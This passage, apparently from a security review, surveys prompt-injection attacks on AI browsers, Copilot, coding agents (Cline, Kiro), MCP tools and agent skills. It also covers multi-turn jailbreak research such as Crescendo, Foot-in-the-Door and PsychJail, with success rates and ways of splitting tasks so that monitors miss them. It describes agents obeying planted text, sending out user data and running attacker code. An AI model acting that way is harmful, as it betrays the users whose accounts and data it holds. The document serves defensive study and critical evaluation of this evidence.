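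By October, Brave had found related problems in Comet and other AI browsers. Some let users ask about a screenshot, which could contain instructions that a person couldn't see. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib concluded that the problem was "systemic" to AI browsers. Willison noted that Brave's article didn't make clear whether the browser makers had fixed these flaws.

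### OpenAI's tests of Atlas

People demonstrated similar attacks on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, within days of its release in October 2025. Fortune (2025) described one in which a web page had buttons with a hidden copy command. When the agent clicked a button, the page could replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without noticing. Atlas had some protection against misuse of the user's accounts. A "logged-out mode" let the agent browse without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode" was meant to keep the user's attention on the agent when it worked on sensitive sites.

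Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company trained to attack its browser agent. The attacker writes a piece of planted text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it. The attacker gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises and retests the text several times before settling on a final version. Training rewards it for attacks that work.

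In OpenAI's main example, the attacking model puts an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says that other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies that its human testers and outside researchers hadn't reported.

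OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, changed some of the safeguards around it, and released the update to all Atlas users. It didn't give success rates from before or after the update, so we can't tell how much it helped. It also isn't clear how closely the example matched what a customer would have experienced. OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, but it doesn't mention a confirmation request in the resignation example. The user may have approved one, or the agent may have failed to ask. The difference matters because most people would presumably notice a request to approve their own resignation.

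OpenAI argues that it can find attacks before outsiders do because it has more computing power and can see reasoning that it hides from the public. That is probably an advantage, but finding an attack first only helps if it resembles the ones outsiders would find, and they can write text to plant in any email, document or web page that the agent might read.

The company wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. This matches David C's view that a complete remedy may never arrive, even though the company has a commercial reason to sound more optimistic.

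OpenAI therefore advises users to choose logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't need their accounts, which would have prevented the theft from Gmail in an attack like the one on Comet. It also suggests giving the agent specific tasks instead of asking it to handle a whole inbox. This probably helps, but the user in the resignation example had asked for something quite specific.

### Copilot again, in 2026

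A year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, researchers at the data-security company Varonis extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot using a partly similar method. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, which begins when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains text that Copilot's search page treats as the employee's request. Copilot then searches the mailbox and puts what it finds into the address of an image.

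Microsoft's protection turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then. The list of approved image sites still applied, but it included Microsoft's search engine Bing, which could fetch an outside address much as Teams had in EchoLeak. The published example took the title of an email, which can include a login code. Varonis argues that the same method could expose anything the employee can access. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, says the company has fully mitigated it.

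In August, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another attack that starts with a link, this time on Copilot Personal, the version for individual users. Normally a link could only fill in Copilot's text box, and the user had to press Enter to send the request. The researchers found a way to skip that step, partly by asking Copilot why it couldn't be skipped and following up on its explanations.

Once the request ran, Copilot could search services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. The researchers got data out by having Copilot use its ability to fetch and summarise web pages to visit an address with the data added to the end. This happened even if the user closed the tab immediately. A separate flaw let a web page add instructions to Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary of the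 page.

Because Copilot fetched the address, the request looked like one for any other page it might summarise. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes the same detection problem in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. An email led the tool to search a connected Gmail account and send data from OpenAI's servers to an attacker's address, so the theft might leave no trace on the user's computer or in an employer's monitoring of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their controlled tests.

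Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on 18 August 2026. Microsoft applied them on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Microsoft has also patched other Copilot flaws that Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes, including another way to extract data.

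The two link attacks only partly fit the usual definition of indirect injection. An outsider writes the text, but the harness places it where the user's own request would go. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages wouldn't help, because the model receives this text as if the user had typed it. A more familiar fix is to have the software wait for the user to read and send any request that came from a link. The software can enforce this rule without relying on the model.

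### The cases compared

The sources for this table identify no victims outside tests. The repair column records what the maker or the researchers reported, and a product repaired against one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

| Product and case | Entry point | Action obtained | User involvement | Grade of evidence | Repair status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Email from any sender | Sent data from the context to an outside server | Asks Copilot a question that retrieves the email | Product demonstration | Repaired in May 2025, after an incomplete fix in April |
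| Google Gemini, calendar invitations | Title of an invitation | Deleted events, took emails, controlled home devices | Asks Gemini an ordinary question | Product demonstration | Google deployed mitigations |
| Copilot Studio, CVE-2026-21520 | Form on a SharePoint site | Emailed customer data to an outside address | None | Product demonstration | Patched in January 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Comment on a web page | Took a one-time password from Gmail and posted it publicly | Clicks a button to summarise the page | Product demonstration | Incomplete when Brave last updated its August 2025 report |
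| ChatGPT Atlas, resignation email | Email in the user's inbox | Sent a letter of resignation | Asks for an out-of-office reply | Between simulated test and product demonstration, by the maker | Update released by December 2025; OpenAI expects new attacks |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | Text inside a link | Sent the title of an email to an outside server | Clicks the link | Product demonstration | Fully mitigated, according to Microsoft |
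| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | Text inside a link | Sent data from connected accounts to an outside server | Clicks the link | Product demonstration | Patched in August 2026 |

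## Attacks on coding agents and their connected tools

A coding agent writes software for a programmer by reading and editing the project's files, running commands to test the result, and trying again if the test fails. When Greshake and colleagues planted comments for GitHub Copilot in 2023, Copilot could only suggest code, which a programmer still had to accept and run. Later agents run code themselves, often under the programmer's account. An attacker whose planted instruction works can then do much of what the programmer could do, including copying passwords and logging in to the company's servers.

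Coding agents also read a lot of text written by strangers. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, anyone can usually report a problem with a public project (an "issue") or propose a change to it (a "pull request"). Agents also read the documentation for packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish for programmers to build on. Documentation is full of instructions to install or run software, so a planted instruction doesn't stand out.

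The damage can also spread beyond the programmer. An attacker who takes over a popular program's release process can send altered software to everyone who installs it, which is known as a supply-chain attack. The makers of a coding agent suffered such an attack in February 2026.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs, by its makers' count. In December 2025 its maintainers set up a bot based on Anthropic's model Claude to sort the issues people opened on Cline's GitHub page. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the company's account of what went wrong. Whenever anyone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine on which Claude read the issue and could run commands. Rizwan calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any of them could in effect run commands on that machine.

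The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes his tests on a copy of the project. The bot's software inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions, so he wrote a title that presented installing a package as routine preparation. Claude installed it in every test. A package can run commands during installation, so the title didn't need to contain anything obviously harmful, and the model had no chance to inspect those commands before they ran.

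This alone wouldn't have let anyone publish software as Cline. The bot's machine could read the project's code, which was public anyway, and write to its issues. The only secret directly accessible was Cline's key for using Claude.

But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache of files to save time. Cline's nightly release job loaded some of its components from this cache, so an attacker who controlled the bot's machine could replace them with altered ones, which the release job would then run. The release job held the access tokens for publishing Cline. Cline used these tokens for nightly test versions, but they also worked for full releases.

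Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times over the next five weeks, but got no reply beyond a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which programmers install many packages. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all of them.

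On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The unauthorised release didn't affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

### How many machines?

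The usual figure of 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity, a security company whose monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, gives the number as about 4,000 but doesn't explain how it was counted. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, refers to machines in its headline but to downloads in its text.

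The number of downloads can differ a lot from the number of affected machines. One machine may download a package several times, and automated build systems and security scanners download packages too. Some users also set npm to ignore the kind of installation script that delivered OpenClaw. Rizwan does not say how many machines were affected.

The count of 4,000 downloads is believable because it is close to the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of machines that received OpenClaw is unknown and probably lower. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which at least confirms that the software reached some computers.

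Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the attack was. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with wide access to the computer, which an attacker could use to get back in. Plate, who works for the security company Endor Labs, writes that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thinks the attack was more like a prank. Plate's reading fits the installation command better, since the command only installed OpenClaw. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed users' data. However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish a version of Cline that stole users' passwords.

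### What the injection caused

Nobody has published direct evidence of how the attacker obtained the token, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method is publicly unconfirmed. Rizwan describes the prompt injection as something an attacker could have done, and Khan calls the issue bot the most obvious way in.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence that someone used it. Michael Bargury, investigating with an AI tool, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation had opened it on Cline's page on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published anything, with planted text in the title. The text closely followed tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project. About five minutes after opening the issue, the account closed it and changed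 its title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release job failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache tampering, possibly with a tool Khan had written.

Bargury has high confidence that the owner of this account stole the token and made the release. He suspects the owner was a bug hunter showing off, partly because the same account had attacked a test project at another company, New Relic, using a method that involved no AI. But he couldn't recover the script that the planted text was meant to run, so the public evidence is limited to an attempted injection, signs of tampering a few days later, and a token that somebody eventually used. The attacker probably got in through the injection, but could have used another route.

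If prompt injection was used, it gave the attacker the ability to run commands on a temporary machine with few permissions. The rest of the attack depended on ordinary security failures. If the release job hadn't loaded files from the shared cache, the attacker would have needed another way to reach the tokens. If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the attacker couldn't have used it for the 17 February release, even after a successful injection. Plate adds that Cline had already adopted a safer publishing method with short-lived credentials, but apparently hadn't turned off the old tokens.

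The injection still mattered because it made the first step so easy. Khan points out that an outsider would previously have had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or exploit some other flaw in the automated jobs. Here, anyone with a free GitHub account could try to get in by opening an issue. The release counts as confirmed harm. The attack probably began with prompt injection, and poor handling of credentials let it go as far as it did.

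Cline has since removed the bot, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and turned off long-lived npm tokens. Microsoft reports a similar attempt, in which someone hid instructions in issues on a copy of a large documentation project where an AI bot could propose changes to the files. Microsoft believes this person was using the copy to test which instructions worked before trying or disclosing them elsewhere.

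### Kiro and the limits of one approval

Cline's bot ran without anyone watching, but most coding agents have a programmer at the keyboard and a harness that asks for permission before risky actions. A demonstration on Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), showed that these approval prompts can fail if they cover the wrong actions.

Fishbein (2026), in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, describes a web page that looked like ordinary documentation but also contained text that a person couldn't see. The attack on Kiro went as follows:

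1. The programmer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions.
2. Kiro asked for permission to open an unfamiliar address, and the programmer gave it.
3. Following the hidden text, Kiro changed the file that lists its MCP servers, without asking.
4. Kiro loaded the new list and started the server on it, which ran the attacker's code on the programmer's computer.

The third step was possible because Kiro protected some files from unapproved changes but not this one. Each entry in the list includes the command that starts a server, so anyone who can write to the file can choose a command for Kiro to run. Kiro sometimes warned that the list had changed, but loaded it regardless of the programmer's answer.

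The attack worked within one or two attempts in the researchers' tests. In the demonstration, the code only sent the computer's name, the username and the type of operating system to a server the researchers controlled, but it could have run any command available to the programmer. The programmer's request made the attack easier, because telling an agent to follow a page's instructions gives those instructions some authority. The programmer did not know that the page contained a second set. Fishbein writes that a request to summarise the page would also be enough, but in the published demonstration the programmer asks the agent to follow the page's instructions.

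This flaw is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-10591, which also involves Kiro changing files it shouldn't. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes weak limits on Kiro's file-writing tool. It credits a different security company, Cymulate, and its example is a different file, whose commands can run when a programmer opens a folder. Fishbein writes that Amazon decided not to issue a CVE for her finding. The basic cause of both flaws is that the agent could write to files that determine which commands run.

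Both flaws are now fixed. AWS says version 0.11 fixes the CVE, and Fishbein confirmed that her attack no longer worked in version 0.11.130. Amazon had fixed a similar flaw before. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, on the day of its release in July 2025 the agent could add malicious MCP servers through a settings file with the same name, and Amazon fixed that flaw within weeks. The earlier file appears to belong to a single project and the later one to the user's whole account, so the first fix may have covered only the project file.

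### Text that the reviewer can't see

An MCP server connects coding agents to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for storing code and managing software projects. In a demonstration on the platform, a reviewer using the normal interface saw no sign that anything was missing, whereas Kiro's user could at least have looked at the web page's code.

According to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, a flaw in Azure DevOps lets an attacker hide instructions in the description of a pull request. The web page leaves out comments in the description, but the API returns them to coding agents. If a programmer asks an agent to review the pull request, a hidden instruction can lead the agent to take other actions with the programmer's permissions, which may include actions in projects that the attacker can't open.

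The attacker needs access to one project, which rules out most strangers but not a contractor or someone with a stolen password. In companies that separate their projects to limit such damage, the agent gives the attacker a way from one project into another, which is a confused-deputy problem. Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed the problem and its urgency. Without a confirmed fix, it is safer to assume that the flaw is still open.

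### Instructions by design

A developer can train a model to distrust commands in a pull request, because a pull request is mainly something to review. But coding agents also load text written to direct them, such as the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies and the harness adds to the context. Chu warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in these descriptions to steal data, and that an agent can't distinguish such a server from an honest one.

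Another example is a skill, which is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular job, such as making presentations. The harness lists each skill's name and a short description in the system prompt, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them. People can download skills from online marketplaces, much as they install packages, and few read them in full.

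*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures what happens when a skill contains a planted instruction. It combines 23 skills, 71 planted instructions and a set of ordinary tasks into 202 test cases. In 76 cases, the instruction was one an agent should never follow, such as locking the user's files and sending the password to a stranger. In the other 126, the right response depended on the circumstances.

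One of these context-dependent instructions, in a skill for making presentations, directs the agent to back up every edited file to a central server. This is sensible if the server belongs to the user's company, but it is theft if the server belongs to an attacker. The researchers added one of two policies to the system prompt to establish whether the backup was allowed. The first approved such backups, so the agent was right to make them, while the second prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations, so making a backup counted as a security failure. Testing both versions prevented an agent from appearing safe just by refusing everything.

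Schmotz and colleagues tested real coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which makes the test more realistic than one with a mock assistant. It still counts as a simulated test because the researchers prepared the tasks and installed the malicious skills themselves. The highest attack success rate was 80%. They also ran each plainly harmful instruction five times, varying the skill, the position of the text and the user's task. With most models, more than half of these instructions worked at least once.

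That second result allows five tries, so it looks worse than a rate per run would. If the runs were independent, a 13% success rate per run would be enough to reach about 50%. The five-run figure may matter more to an attacker who can publish many versions of a skill, while the rate per run is more relevant to a user who installs one skill and uses it once. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of context-dependent cases, with 139 in its main chart and 126 in its list of the benchmark's contents.

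Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models and simple filters won't solve the problem. Tests on models from early 2026 can't establish whether this will hold for later models. But the backup example gives good reason to expect filters to struggle, because the skill file alone doesn't show whether the user's company has approved the server.

### The 50–80% claim

People often cite a success rate of 50–80% for prompt injection against coding agents, but the claim has no clear origin. Skill-Inject reports similar rates, above 50% for most models and up to 80%, though this may be a coincidence.

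If the 50–80% claim does come from Skill-Inject, it combines two numbers that don't form a range. The highest attack success rate in the paper is 80%, while 50% is a threshold that attacks exceeded against most models when the attacker had five tries. Both figures assume that the user has already installed a malicious skill, so neither measures the chance that a planted issue, web page or pull request will take over a coding agent. Without an identified source, nobody can check which agents or attacks the claim refers to.

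### Counting vulnerable MCP tools

Even a non-malicious MCP server can pass on an attacker's text, for example when one of its tools fetches a web page. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) examined 177 tools on 20 widely used servers for this weakness. Human evaluators confirmed that 95 of the tools, or 54%, were vulnerable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues counted a tool as "vulnerable" if text that an outsider controls can travel through it to the model in a form that could carry an attack, and if some further conditions were met. They didn't rely on attack success rates, which they argue depend too much on the wording of the attack and the choice of model. Their test covers the stage of an attack where planted text gets read, not whether the model follows it. A tool for reading web pages can hardly avoid passing on strangers' text, so the 54% doesn't mean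 that attacks on these tools work half the time. The servers were also popular ones and not a random sample, so the share among all MCP tools could be quite different.

The researchers wanted to know whether someone could find these weaknesses without testing a server or reading its code. The code is often unavailable, since 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry ran remotely and offered outsiders neither a software package nor a link to the source code. Testing a live server may mean planting attack text where other people's agents could read it.

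They therefore built MCPSEC, a program in which a language model reads only the names, descriptions and input formats of a server's tools and works out how an outsider's text might get through. It flagged 94 of the 95 vulnerable tools, at an average cost of $1.65 per server, while a simpler AI agent given the same job flagged 81. These figures don't include safe tools that either program flagged by mistake.

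The study also reports that 132 tools, or 92.3%, passed outside data to the model without cleaning it. That percentage implies a total of 143 tools; out of 177, the share would be about 75%. With either total, most of these tools rely on the model or the harness to handle text written by strangers.

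## Gradual manipulation over a conversation

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user works toward a forbidden answer or action gradually over several turns (a turn is one message and the model's reply). The user can read each reply before deciding what to write next, while an outsider who plants text in an email has to guess what the assistant will do with it.

### How small requests add up

The model's earlier replies stay in its context and shape its later ones, so a user can ask an acceptable question first and build the next request on the answer.

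Three Microsoft researchers, Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, described an attack of this kind in 2024 and named it Crescendo. It starts with a harmless question and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps that build on what the model has already written. Their paper's title begins *Great, now write an article about that*, which could be one of these steps. A filter that reads only this message would miss the dangerous subject, which is in the model's previous reply.

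Another attack, Foot-in-the-Door, builds on a series of small agreements. It is named after the psychological effect in which people who grant a small favour may become more willing to grant a larger one. Once a model has agreed to several small requests, its context shows an assistant that has helped at every step, and another helpful reply is a likely continuation, even though the model has no reputation for consistency to protect.

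A monitor could read the whole conversation instead of one message. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, groups the attacks partly by how much a monitor would need to see. A monitor that reads the full conversation can see gradual escalation. But if the user divides the task among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards, the monitor has to link those conversations, even though each may look harmless on its own. The review's experiments cover only attacks within a single conversation, so its account of divided tasks is based on analysis alone.

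A monitor can update its estimate of the risk after every message instead of waiting until the conversation ends. It would have to tolerate many innocent conversations, though, because students and journalists also start with general questions and move on to specific ones.

### Order or length

One explanation for why these attacks work is that a long conversation weakens a model's safety training, whatever the conversation contains. A competing explanation is that they work mainly because of how the requests are arranged. If length is the cause, a developer could reduce the risk by limiting how much of the conversation the model receives, but if the arrangement is the cause, the developer needs some way to recognise where a conversation is heading.

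Li and colleagues tested these explanations in two experiments. In the first, they put the same forbidden requests to four models in three ways. In the direct version, they simply asked. In the persistent version, they asked again after each refusal, with slightly different wording, up to a fixed number of attempts. In the escalating version, based on Foot-in-the-Door, they began with safe questions on a related subject and gradually moved to more sensitive ones.

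| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence was barely better than asking once, with an average success rate of about 27% compared with 24%, while escalation reached 73%. The persistent and escalating conversations were of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Unlike an escalating conversation, a persistent one fills up with refusals, which may make another refusal more likely, and gives the model no background on the subject. The experiment shows that leading up to a request works much better than persistence, but not whether the order of the earlier questions matters.

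The second experiment tests order more directly. Li and colleagues placed a series of preparatory questions before each forbidden one and kept the number of turns the same. The preparatory questions either rose steadily from mild to harmful, stayed mild, or mixed the levels in random order.

| Model | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
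| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues report that the rising series did best on all seven models, though it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. It beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model was tested on about 50 requests and that some of the smaller gaps are differences of two or three requests.

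Another reason for caution is that a further test in the same paper gave different results. It also raised the harmfulness of the questions in even steps, but the final success rate was 96% on ChatGLM, compared with 74% in the earlier test, and 68% on Llama-3, compared with 82%. The two tests may have differed in some details. The researchers then tried uneven steps and found no pacing that suited every model. One uneven schedule raised the rate on Llama-3 from 68% to 96% but lowered it on Qwen2 from 100% to 28%.

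Order therefore matters on some models, and the best order depends on the model. Conversation length may also matter, but only the experiments with persistent requests compared short conversations with long ones. Most of the models are small or several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

Li and colleagues also kept the number of turns and retries constant while giving the attacking system more freedom to plan. The success rate against the more recent Gemini 3.1 Flash rose from 27% with a fixed plan to 34% when the attacker adjusted its plan in response to feedback, and to 47% when a group of cooperating models planned the attack. Three other models showed the same pattern. The stronger attackers had more planning resources as well as more freedom, so this test can't separate the effects of the two, but it suggests that the attacker's skill matters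 even when the number of turns is fixed.

### Taking the attacks apart

Published attacks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes one better than another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, divide a multi-turn attack into five parts that they can swap between attacks:

- a judge, usually another language model, which decides whether a reply counts as a success
- a strategy, which sets the general course of the conversation
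- a message writer, which turns the strategy into actual messages
- a refiner, which rewrites a message that has failed
- a controller, which decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop

Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five published attacks with 159 harmful requests on four models. With a large budget, each attack followed its original rules and could exchange up to 50 messages with the model. With a small budget, it had 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They scored the replies first with each attack's usual judge and then by requiring three different judges to agree. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

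| Attack | Large budget, usual judge | Small budget, usual judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo ranks last in the first column but second in the last column. Its success rate hardly depends on the budget, while Foot-in-the-Door loses most of its apparent success when the other judges have to agree. The last column may understate the true rate, since one overly strict judge can veto a real success. Still, the table shows that a high published rate can come from a generous budget or a lenient judge.

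This affects the experiments on order, since Li and colleagues used Foot-in-the-Door for their escalating requests. A lenient judge would also raise the rates for direct and persistent requests, but probably by less, because escalation is more likely to produce partial answers. The gap between escalation and persistence may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then started from Crescendo and replaced one part at a time. Replacing the message writer had the largest effect, and replacing the refiner or controller had a moderate one. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after seeing the model's previous reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. Combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's refiner and controller produced an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. So part of the advantage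 of a conversation may be that the attacker can react to the model's replies, an effect that message order and conversation length don't fully capture.

A single fixed strategy also did about as well as a collection of different ones once the attacker could run the whole attack several times. Repeated runs of the same strategy produced different conversations, and some succeeded where others had failed. A success rate measured over many runs therefore depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets.

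### One message compared with six

All five attacks in MT-JailBench use several turns, so the benchmark can't show whether an attacker needs more than one. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with single messages. They built a set of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, with 2,665 different harmful aims, and ran it on five models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini.

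The results depended heavily on which model was the judge. With one try per conversation, the success rate against the DeepSeek model was 83% according to Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, and 27% according to GPT-4o mini. With ten tries, the rates rose to 97% and 78%. The judges agreed more closely on GPT-4.1 mini, with rates of 75% and 80% with one try and 88% and 93% with ten.

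People who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies agreed with the GPT judge in only 13% of cases. They agreed with Llama Guard in 77%, but it marked as unsafe 60% of the replies they considered harmless. Neither judge gives a reliable rate of harmful replies for this model.

To compare conversations with single messages, Song and colleagues had another system write one-message attacks with the same aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8% (probably percentage points).

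This seems to support the view that length matters, but the comparison favours the conversations. They were selected for the collection because they had succeeded against a group of models, and the judges at that stage included the same two. The one-message attacks came from a different generator, apparently without the same selection. Song and colleagues also picked the five categories because single messages did badly there, so part of the improvement could be chance. The six-turn conversations were not longer versions of the two-turn ones, so the attacks differed in more than length.

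### Success on the first message

A fairer test would follow a single attacker and record the turn on which it succeeds. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PsychJail* with a small model they trained to persuade other models. At each turn, the model assessed the target's reaction, chose a technique from social psychology, such as storytelling or an appeal to evidence, and wrote a message. It had five turns per conversation, and its average success rate was 87.3% against four small open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral.

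Most of those successes came from the first message alone, which worked on 63–71% of the 543 requests. The median successful turn was the first for all four targets, and the mean ranged from 1.20 to 1.37 across them. The second turn added between 11 and 28 percentage points, and the paper's totals imply that the last three turns together added about two or three. A persuasive opening message therefore accounts for most of the 87.3%, so the figure should not be read as the effect of five turns of pressure.

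The training partly explains this. Feng and colleagues rewarded early success more, with a success on the first turn earning five times as much as an equally good one on the fifth. A persuasive opening message was usually enough, although they argued that this reward wouldn't reduce the attack to a single message because a model would refuse a blunt opening request. When they removed the extra reward for speed, attacks on the Alibaba model took more turns to succeed, and their success rate fell slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%.

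Attacks on more resistant models might also need more turns. The first message succeeded less often against Mistral's model than against the other three, but by the second turn the success rate was highest against Mistral's. And Crescendo can't succeed on its first message if that message asks only a harmless question. PsychJail's result means that a test can be labeled "multi-turn" even when the later turns contribute very little, but it doesn't mean that gradual escalation is useless.

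### From forbidden answers to forbidden actions

In these tests, an attack succeeds when the model writes something it should have refused to write. The same kind of pressure can lead an agent to take an action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition on the security company Gray Swan's platform, in which contestants attacked simulated agents.

One of these agents plays a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt gives the current user's ID and forbids it to look up or disclose anyone else's records. In the published example, a contestant persuades the clerk over several messages to call the lookup tool for another patient and reveal what it finds.

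Such an attack is easier to score than a forbidden answer because the record of tool calls shows whose file the clerk opened, leaving a judge less to interpret. It is also harder to stop at a late stage, because a monitor can withhold a dangerous answer after the model has written it but has to catch a dangerous tool call before the harness runs it.

The rule protecting the other patients exists only as text in the prompt. In a well-designed clinic system, the patient database would check who had logged in and reject requests for anyone else's records, whatever the user had said to the model. The example is therefore a simulated test of whether a user can persuade a model to break a rule, and it doesn't show that a clinic with such a check would leak records. The competition's direct attacks on confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate long conversations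 from single messages, so it isn't a rate for gradual manipulation.

Demonstrations on named products are scarcer in this research than in the work on indirect injection. None of these five studies took over a finished assistant with access to real users' data, as researchers did with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Comet. The tests on commercial models such as GPT-5 come closest, because their results may reflect the company's safeguards as well as the model, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues note. Two cases on named products involve some gradual questioning, but neither is a clear example. In the Bing Chat demonstration, the chatbot pressured the user. Varonis' researchers questioned Copilot at length to develop CoSnitch, but the finished attack needed only a click.

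The shortage doesn't mean that products resist gradual manipulation. Users who manipulate their own assistants mostly get data they could already see, so the attack is more useful against an agent that serves many people, such as one run by a clinic or a shop. Outside researchers can't easily test those agents without risking access to other people's records.

### What a multi-turn result should state

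MT-JailBench and PsychJail both report results for Chain of Attack against 8-billion-parameter models from Meta's Llama 3 family, using requests from the same collection. The attack's success rate is 83.7% in MT-JailBench, with the large budget and the attack's usual judge, and 2.5% in PsychJail. The model versions and selections of requests differed slightly, but differences in budget, judge and implementation probably explain most of the gap.

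Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, likewise stress that jailbreak success depends on the number of attempts, the evaluator and the defences in place. They want researchers to fix the number of attempts before testing. A multi-turn result needs to state at least the following before anyone can compare it with another:

- The turn limit, and the turn on which the successes came. PsychJail allowed five turns, but most successes took one.
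- The number of retries, meaning how often the attacker may rewrite a failed message, and the total number of exchanges with the model. Ten exchanges and fifty can rank the same attacks differently.
- The rules for resets, meaning whether the attacker may return to an earlier point or start again. A reset removes refusals from the context, and a report that counts only the final conversation hides the failed ones. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 points when Zhang, Wei and colleagues banned restarts and tightened the other limits.
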